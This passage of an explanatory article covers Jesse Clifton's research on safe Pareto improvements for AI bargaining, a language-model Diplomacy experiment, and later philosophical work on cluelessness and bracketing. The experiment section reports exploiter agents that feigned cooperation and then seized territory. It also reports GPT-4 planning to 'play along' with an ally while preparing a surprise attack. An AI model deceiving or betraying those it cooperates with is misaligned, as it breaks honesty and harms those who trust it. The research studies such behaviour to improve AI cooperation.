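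Each assistant is a program that can read the other. Suppose A thinks B has probably submitted the program "choose X if A's program is 'always X', otherwise choose Y", so that B yields only if A is committed to X. A's best reply is "always X". If B thinks the same about A, B submits "always Y", and both get 0. Each program was the best choice given its owner's beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. This is called a subjective equilibrium, and it is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium because neither side has to predict the other correctly.

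A renegotiation program adds a step to the player's default program, the one the player would otherwise have used. It first checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other and looks up the improvement it is set to make on that result. If both programs are set to make the same improvement, they carry it out. In every other case, the program runs its default. If both assistants here have the instruction "replace any mismatch with Z", each player gets 1 instead of 0.

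A player might fear that willingness to renegotiate weakens its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that it doesn't if the player is certain that others won't punish that willingness, meaning that when renegotiation fails, their programs respond just as they would have to the player's default program. Being willing to renegotiate then makes no difference when renegotiation fails, and can only help when the other programs accept the same improvement. To conclude that players will choose programs that renegotiate, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assumed that players prefer such programs when the expected payoffs are equal.

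### Bargaining over the fallback

The players may also disagree about which improvement to use. If A wants to replace every mismatch with X and B wants to replace it with Y, their programs specify different improvements and both players get 0 again. Oesterheld and Conitzer had called this the SPI selection problem. It could recreate the original bargaining problem one step later.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly answered it. In their second design, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the failed one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each player's set may depend on the other player's program.

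Suppose A at first accepts only X, worth 3 to A and 1 to B. A can add every outcome worth exactly 1 to B and at least 1 to A, including lotteries over the slots. None of these additions gives B more than X does, so B has no reason to refuse X in the hope of something better. B can likewise add every outcome worth exactly 1 to A and at least 1 to B. The two enlarged sets share only one point, where each player gets 1, and the assistants meet at Z.

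In general, each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. The efficient outcomes in this game are X, Y and the lotteries between them. A's lowest payoff among these is 1, at Y, and B's is also 1, at X, so each is guaranteed 1. This is more than the 0.75 that each expects in the game's third equilibrium, where both randomise, but only half of what each would average by taking turns.

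Letting the sets depend on the other program protects A. Suppose a version of B would have agreed to a lottery worth 2 to A and 0.8 to B. If A always accepted the outcome worth 1 to each, the fixed rule might choose that outcome, and A would get 1 instead of 2. A avoids this by accepting that outcome only with opponents against whom it would otherwise have got no more than 1.

The guarantee depends on what players believe about punishment. A must be certain that, if it adds these outcomes, B will change its own set only by adding outcomes of the same kind. The paper treats this as plausible because the additions give B no motive to do anything else. B would violate the assumption if it took any flexibility as a sign of weakness and became more demanding, and the paper leaves open which realistic conditions would lead B to do so. The paper also assumes that players know each other's payoffs,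 can read each other's code perfectly, and accept additional outcomes when doing so leaves them no worse off.

The players must also use the same rule for choosing from the overlap, just as they must use the same programming language. The paper argues that they have no conflict of interest over which rule to use, because they can reach the same results under another rule by narrowing their sets to a single point.

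No similar argument raises the guarantee further. If A also offered to take turns, for 2 each, a B that would have accepted X could now refuse it and insist on 2. Repeated rounds don't solve this either. Clifton and his coauthors constructed a case in which both players improve on the previous result in every round but still finish barely above the minimum. Each player offers very little because it expects the other to concede almost everything at the end.

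The comparison holds each player's default fixed, but a fallback may also change how players bargain, a drawback that the word "safe" can hide. In the meeting game without a fallback, A risks getting 0 by insisting on X. With Z as the fallback, A gets 3 by insisting if B yields, and 1 if B insists on Y, which is what A would get by giving way. Insisting is therefore never worse for A than giving way, and the same holds for B. Two players who would have settled on X or Y, with 4 to share, may both insist and end up with 2 between them. Each still gets at least 1, and in disputes where failure means catastrophe, that minimum may be well worth the lower total.

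### Language models in Welfare Diplomacy

As this theory developed, Clifton and Alan Chan supervised an experiment testing whether existing language models could cooperate in a complicated game. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) adapted the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. Hannah Erlebach worked on the paper as a CLR summer fellow.

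In the standard game, the first player to capture 18 supply centres wins. One player's gain is always another's loss, and a good player needs to deceive and betray. The new version runs for a fixed number of years and has no winner. Players try to collect as many welfare points as possible, and each winter they earn points equal to their supply centres minus their military units. Everyone can therefore gain by disarming, but other players can easily take supply centres from a country without an army. The new version was meant to reward cooperation more than deceit, which put the idea of differential progress into practice.

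The models tested were GPT-4, in both its chat-trained and base versions, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B, all without further training. Each model played five games, with copies of it playing all seven powers for ten years. The score was the geometric mean of the players' points per year, which is high only if no player does very badly. The highest possible score is about 4.8, which players reach by dividing the board's 34 centres as evenly as possible and disarming in the first winter.

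GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than choosing moves at random, so most of the models failed to cooperate to any useful degree even with copies of themselves. Scores were higher in games with more rounds of messages.

Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two players with exploiters. An exploiter played like GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players had at most ten units left. It then switched to a program trained to win standard Diplomacy and seized territory. It disarmed and collected its points once it held more than ten centres or only two years remained. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map than one, but the less successful of the two gained less than a lone exploiter did. Mukobi and colleagues described the victims as "extremely dovish and credulous"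 because they kept attributing peaceful motives to a neighbour long after it had attacked.

High scores among copies therefore showed little about whether a model could protect a peace. The evidence is also thin, with only one exploitation game for each choice of exploiters. The same GPT-4 played less trustingly under the standard rules. As England, it planned to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a surprise attack, so at least some of its mildness came from the game and its instructions. The models date from 2023, several generations before those of late 2026, so the results are no guide to how current systems would play.

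Later researchers have also tested language models in games where players read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner in which the models behaved both cooperatively and deceptively. The paper includes conditional disclosure and SPIs among the approaches to making commitments safer.

### From theorems to advice for AI developers

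By the end of 2023, CLR was trying to make the theory usable by developers. Clifton reported work with Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld on how an AI could prove that it had a surrogate goal, perhaps by letting others monitor its computing. They also asked whether advanced AIs would adopt such goals anyway, in which case the research would make no difference. A separate project with Oesterheld and Filip Sondej tried to give surrogate goals to existing language models.

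For 2024, Clifton planned an "overseer's manual" for people in charge of advanced AI. It would recommend SPIs and advise overseers to leave the hardest bargaining questions to wiser successors. He also conceded that the group had a backlog of unpublished research. Most of its 2023 work on SPIs and commitment races was not public.

DiGiovanni now leads the SPI programme. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page in November 2026, he studies how transformative AIs might lose the chance to cooperate later, for instance through decisions made too early, and what frontier AI companies could do about it. He also evaluates how AIs behave and reason when cooperation is at stake.

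## Leaving the Center on Long-Term Risk, and work on cluelessness

Clifton explained his resignation from CLR in a public statement in January 2025. Over the previous year or so, he had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether attempts to reduce s-risks lower or raise expected suffering. He thought the same plausibly holds for any attempt to improve total welfare. The three members of CLR's conceptual research team, DiGiovanni, Macé and Anni Leskelä, had reached a similar view. The rest of the staff and the board had not, and Clifton concluded that it made no sense for him to lead the organisation. For six years he had believed that reducing s-risks was the most important work in the world, and he wrote that he gave up that hope with "no small sense of loss".

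Clifton went to work part-time for Polaris Ventures, the funder behind the Cooperative AI Foundation. He led Polaris's grantmaking on animal welfare and helped with its AI grants, and he spent the rest of his working time on the handover at CLR. Polaris was starting a small animal welfare programme to spread its money over several moral outlooks, not because it had adopted his view.

Clifton gave two reasons for the choice when a reader asked. First, he put some weight on the view that people should ignore considerations they have no idea how to weigh, such as the distant side effects of a grant. That leaves mostly near-term effects, and he thought animal welfare work did best on those. Second, people may have a duty to fight the worst current injustices that doesn't depend on adding up consequences, which would also favor animal welfare work. He admitted that the first view was hard to make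 theoretically satisfying, and he had said in his announcement that cluelessness might undermine animal welfare work too.

His successors were Tristan Cook, as managing director, and Mia Taylor, as interim research director. They accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that researchers are probably unaware of many important considerations. They also accepted that s-risk work is especially fragile, because the outcomes it is meant to prevent are unlikely. They were still convinced that CLR should continue, and planned to reconsider its strategy in light of these doubts and of advances in AI. They did not explain why these difficulties do not amount to cluelessness.

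In November 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed both Clifton and Taylor as trustees, so Clifton helps govern a charity whose central aim he doubts anyone can knowingly advance. When he left, he said he still wanted people who work on s-risks to succeed by their own standards. His main post is now Grants Director at Macroscopic Ventures (formerly Polaris), according to *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), the notice of an essay competition that Macroscopic paid for. Aldred is a grants associate at Macroscopic.

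### What it means to be clueless

A person is clueless about two actions when they cannot say whether the expected total consequences of one are better than, worse than or exactly as good as those of the other. Someone who bets on a fair coin is uncertain but not clueless, because they know the bet's expected value.

The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen illustrated this with two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out bed nets and saves a life for a few thousand dollars. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. The first looks far better, but saving lives also affects population, economic growth, resource use and political stability. Those effects, good or bad, may last for centuries and could outweigh the lives saved.

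Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, describe this state with imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function reflects a permissible way of weighing the evidence. One action is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set and higher under at least one.

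Suppose that a grant is sure to benefit animals alive today by 10 units, compared with doing nothing. Its expected effect on future beings is −1,000 on one admissible probability function, +1,000 on another, and somewhere between on the rest. The total ranges from −990 to +1,010. The grant is better than doing nothing on some functions and worse on others, so the comparison is indeterminate. It remains so if the benefit to the animals doubles, because the range moves only to −980 to +1,020. If the two options were exactly tied, any small added benefit would make the grant better, but here the benefit to the animals would have to reach 1,000.

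Kollin and colleagues regard any choice of one function from the set as arbitrary, including the choice implied by saying that the effects on the future cancel out because the range is centred on zero. They add that people know they have failed to think of many possibilities. There is no principled way to decide how much probability to give to everything one has not thought of, or how good or bad it would be.

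Much therefore depends on how wide the range is. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, doubt that any plausible imprecision would undermine their case. They think no reasonable set contains a function on which $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, because efforts to prevent catastrophe can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a weapon. These examples show only that the sign of an effect can be in doubt. Kollin and colleagues rely on the argument from arbitrariness to argue that the doubt is too deep for a best guess.

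### Bracketing

If every choice looked like the grant, someone who cared only about total consequences would have no reason to choose anything. Bracketing is the rule of setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues offer it as a different theory of what one ought to do, not as a shortcut for finding the action with the best total consequences.

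They developed two forms of bracketing. In bottom-up bracketing, one considers each beneficiary separately, drops those for whom the comparison is indeterminate, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, one looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries whose combined comparison is determinate. An action ranks higher if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one.

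If the future beings in the example count as a single beneficiary, the bottom-up rule drops them and keeps the animals, who gain 10. The top-down rule gives the same answer because the animals alone form a determinate group and adding the future beings makes it indeterminate, so both rules favour the grant.

The two forms give different results in a case with three people, Ann, Ben and Cleo, and an event E whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Each cell lists their welfare in that order.

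| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option B gives a total of 20 whatever happens, and option A only 11. But Ben does better under A if E happens and under B if it doesn't, and the reverse is true for Cleo. The bottom-up rule therefore drops them both and chooses A, because Ann prefers it by 1. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that is certain to turn out worse. The top-down rule drops nobody, because the comparison for all three together is clear, and it chooses B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down form for this reason.

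Both forms can rank options in a circle. Here are three options for Ann and Ben, again with E at any probability:

| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Option B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Option C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Ben could gain or lose from choosing A over B, so only Ann counts, and A ranks above B. The same reasoning ranks B above C. But Ben gains at least 8 from choosing C over A in either case, more than the 2 that Ann loses, so C ranks above A. The ranking is circular because different people are left out of different comparisons. Kollin and colleagues reply that it can be circular because it concerns what to choose, not what is better. When all three options are available, they would permit any of them.

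Circles also expose an agent to a value pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the agent holds A. A trader offers A-minus, which is slightly worse for everyone, then B if the agent refuses, then C if it refuses again. An agent that reasons backwards knows it would accept C at the end, so it would take B in the middle, since B beats C. Its choice at the start is therefore between A-minus and B, and it takes A-minus, although it could have kept A by refusing every trade.

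Kollin and colleagues propose comparing totals first and bracketing afterwards. The agent rules out any plan that is worse in total, on every probability function, than another available plan. C has a higher total than A or A-minus whatever happens, so the agent rules out both. Bracketing then favours B over C, so the agent never takes A-minus. The drawback is that the agent would have taken A-minus in a straight choice between A-minus and B. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think a clear comparison of totals should come first. They are less confident about cases where an agent could gather information that would change whom it sets aside, since their rule may not recommend gathering it. That is a serious gap for grantmakers, who can often pay for research before deciding.

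It is harder to decide what to count as a beneficiary. Many happy people will exist only if the grant goes ahead, and many others only if it does not. If one counts future persons separately, the first group gives a reason to make the grant and the second a reason not to, and top-down bracketing gives no answer. Counting regions of space and time avoids this problem, because a given region may contain a happy person either way, and one can set it aside as unclear. Clifton thinks that regions are much more likely to give usable answers, but that they don't seem to matter morally the way persons do.

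Effects on animals in the near future can produce the same deadlock. Clifton's example is a campaign to reduce meat-eating, which spares farmed animals but may leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than pleasure. If nobody can weigh the two effects against each other, the campaign is better for one of the largest groups and worse for another. He did not say that real campaigns are like this. He has also said that he is not fully convinced by bracketing, partly because a new philosophical idea probably has problems nobody has noticed yet.

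In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) applied the same step to moral views instead of beneficiaries. A clueless person who judges acts only by their total consequences cannot condemn kicking a puppy, since an onlooker might respond by working harder to prevent human extinction. DiGiovanni would set aside any moral view that gives no verdict and follow the others, such as the view that one should obey one's conscience. This preserves ordinary decency and is compatible with Clifton's second reason for working on animal welfare. It does not restore the original case for s-risk work, which rested on total consequences.

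### Ideal Reflection

In *Whose expected value?* (December 2025), Clifton noted that effective altruists often speak of "the" expected value of a project as if it were a fact about the world, although in standard theory expected values depend on a person's beliefs. He suggested that they might mean the expected value that an ideal version of themselves, with the same evidence but vastly greater powers of reasoning, would assign.

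Nobody knows what this ideal agent would think, but people can form expectations about it. Clifton's principle of Ideal Reflection requires a person's own expectations to match these. Write E for the person's expectation, E* for the ideal agent's, and X and Y for total welfare under two projects. Then

E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]]

The principle resembles a rule of ordinary probability theory that one's present expectations equal the average of the expectations one would have after learning more. Here, however, the evidence stays fixed and only the reasoning improves.

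A donor might feel that the grant in the earlier example will help future beings. Under Ideal Reflection, the donor must also ask whether a reasoner who had considered vastly more possibilities, perhaps in quite different terms, would agree. Clifton thinks that people who asked this consistently might become much less certain about the net effects of their projects, and he regards this as a good argument for cluelessness.

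The principle does not imply cluelessness by itself, since a donor who confidently expects the ideal agent to agree with them also satisfies it. Clifton acknowledged that the ideal is hard to define. Defining it requires settling how the agent chooses its starting probabilities, and different ways of reflecting on that may lead to different ideals. He thought this might make people's expectations even more indeterminate. But if the idea of an ideal agent makes no sense, the argument for cluelessness that rests on it also fails.

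### The 2026 competition

DiGiovanni used a similar ideal in a series of essays on unawareness. He argued that an impartial altruist is justified in preferring one action to another only if there is reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves would give it the higher expected value. In his view, we understand the consequences of our actions too coarsely to have such a reason for any pair of actions, so no such preference is justified. In June 2026 Tremlett and Aldred invited essays in reply, with ordinary prizes of up to $2,500 and a special prize of up to $50,000 for a new solution or a decisive critique. Clifton, DiGiovanni and Mogensen were the judges, and the contest received 76 essays.

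Elliott Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, won first place. Take a claim so obscure that its probability could be anything from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. One option saves 100 lives if the claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain life on every probability function, because each might have less than a 1 per cent chance of paying off. But one can toss a fair coin to decide which gamble to take. If the claim has probability p, the expected number of lives saved is

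½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50

The coin toss therefore beats the certain life on every function, and at least one preference is justified after all.

Thornley generalised the point by arguing that, under standard mathematical assumptions, if an action is not the best available on any probability function, some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. He concluded that clueless people should avoid such actions and choose one that is the single best on at least one function. His example of an action to avoid was a $5 gift to Make-A-Wish, since a person could hardly discover by reflection that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. When a reader objected that the three gifts might be equally good, Thornley agreed that this test failed and that a harder one was needed.

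Clifton called it "a really neat argument" but gave three reasons for not being persuaded. First, an action can be best on one function and terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the future, while another view implies that one should leave and campaign for a pause. Second, he did not want such weak support to override other moral views, and Thornley agreed that those views could make an otherwise ruled-out action permissible. Third, Clifton doubted that anyone could tell which actions are best on some function, because the argument about $4.99 and $5.01 might count against almost any real plan.

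His third objection was that once the coin lands, the agent holds one of the two gambles and no longer prefers it to the certain life, so no one should have to prefer the toss beforehand. This is the weakest of the three objections, because the toss has the higher expected value on every function and is therefore better by the definition in Clifton's own paper. He admitted that he had no replacement for that rule. Thornley's argument therefore refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it does little to help choose between large projects, each of which may be best on some function.

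Magnus Vinding's essay, one of two that shared second place, questioned the requirement that all the probability functions agree. If a thousand functions favour an action and one opposes it, the comparison becomes indeterminate, which seems too abrupt. Vinding proposed degrees of preference, based for example on the midpoints of the ranges. Clifton replied that the edges of the ranges are too vague for this. In the grant example, the total has a midpoint of +10. If the best case for future beings were +970 instead of +1,000, the midpoint would be −5, and nobody could defend choosing one best-case figure over the other.

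The other essay, written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defended bottom-up bracketing by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. Clifton found the case compelling but worried about people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose Alice will live happily if we do A and will never exist if we do B. If never existing counts as zero welfare, Alice is better off under A and her interest counts. But the interests of everyone who would live in some future utopia then count too, and since nobody knows which choice makes that utopia more likely, the sum is indeterminate again. Treating the comparison as indeterminate for Alice and setting her aside might restore an answer, but Clifton thought this fitted badly with a theory that starts from what is good for each person.

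The judges did not award the special prize, which remains open. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported that the judges saw some promise in the winning approaches but that their minds had "not been significantly changed". Their verdict is limited evidence for cluelessness, because all three judges had already argued for it in print.

### A critic who rejects cluelessness

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell published a reply that same August, too late for the competition. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), he granted that it is often extremely hard to know what would be best. But he distinguished this from cluelessness, which he took to mean that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated. He compared cluelessness to doubting that the external world exists. He argued that a person can reasonably expect starting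 a nuclear war to make the world worse overall, and should be more confident of this than that DiGiovanni's premises are all true.

Chappell also denied that a precise probability must be arbitrary just because nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. He proposed that good short-run effects make good long-run effects more likely, though with many exceptions. On this view, saving lives and increasing people's ability to run their own lives should generally lead to further good.

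A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who judges that nuclear war would be good in the long run, because the survivors might become more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answered that one can ask this about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that ultimately people have to judge the claims themselves. The commenter replied that evolution has trained human judgement about falling off cliffs, but not about consequences until the end of time.

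The nuclear example is less damaging to Clifton's position than it first appears, because someone who brackets the far future can still condemn the war for what it would do to people alive now. The disagreement matters more for projects like CLR's, whose benefits lie almost entirely in the far future. Chappell's link between short-run and long-run value gives these projects little support, because they have few short-run benefits. Their defenders would have to rely on his other claim, that a careful best guess about the far future can be reasonable.

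In a July 2026 *AMA* ("ask me anything"), DiGiovanni said that enough information about the cosmos, combined with good enough theory, could in principle end cluelessness. He thought this would be very hard, because success at forecasting a few years ahead may not carry over to the far future. Sufficiently advanced AI might manage it, unless some of the relevant facts, such as those about causally disconnected worlds, are impossible to know.
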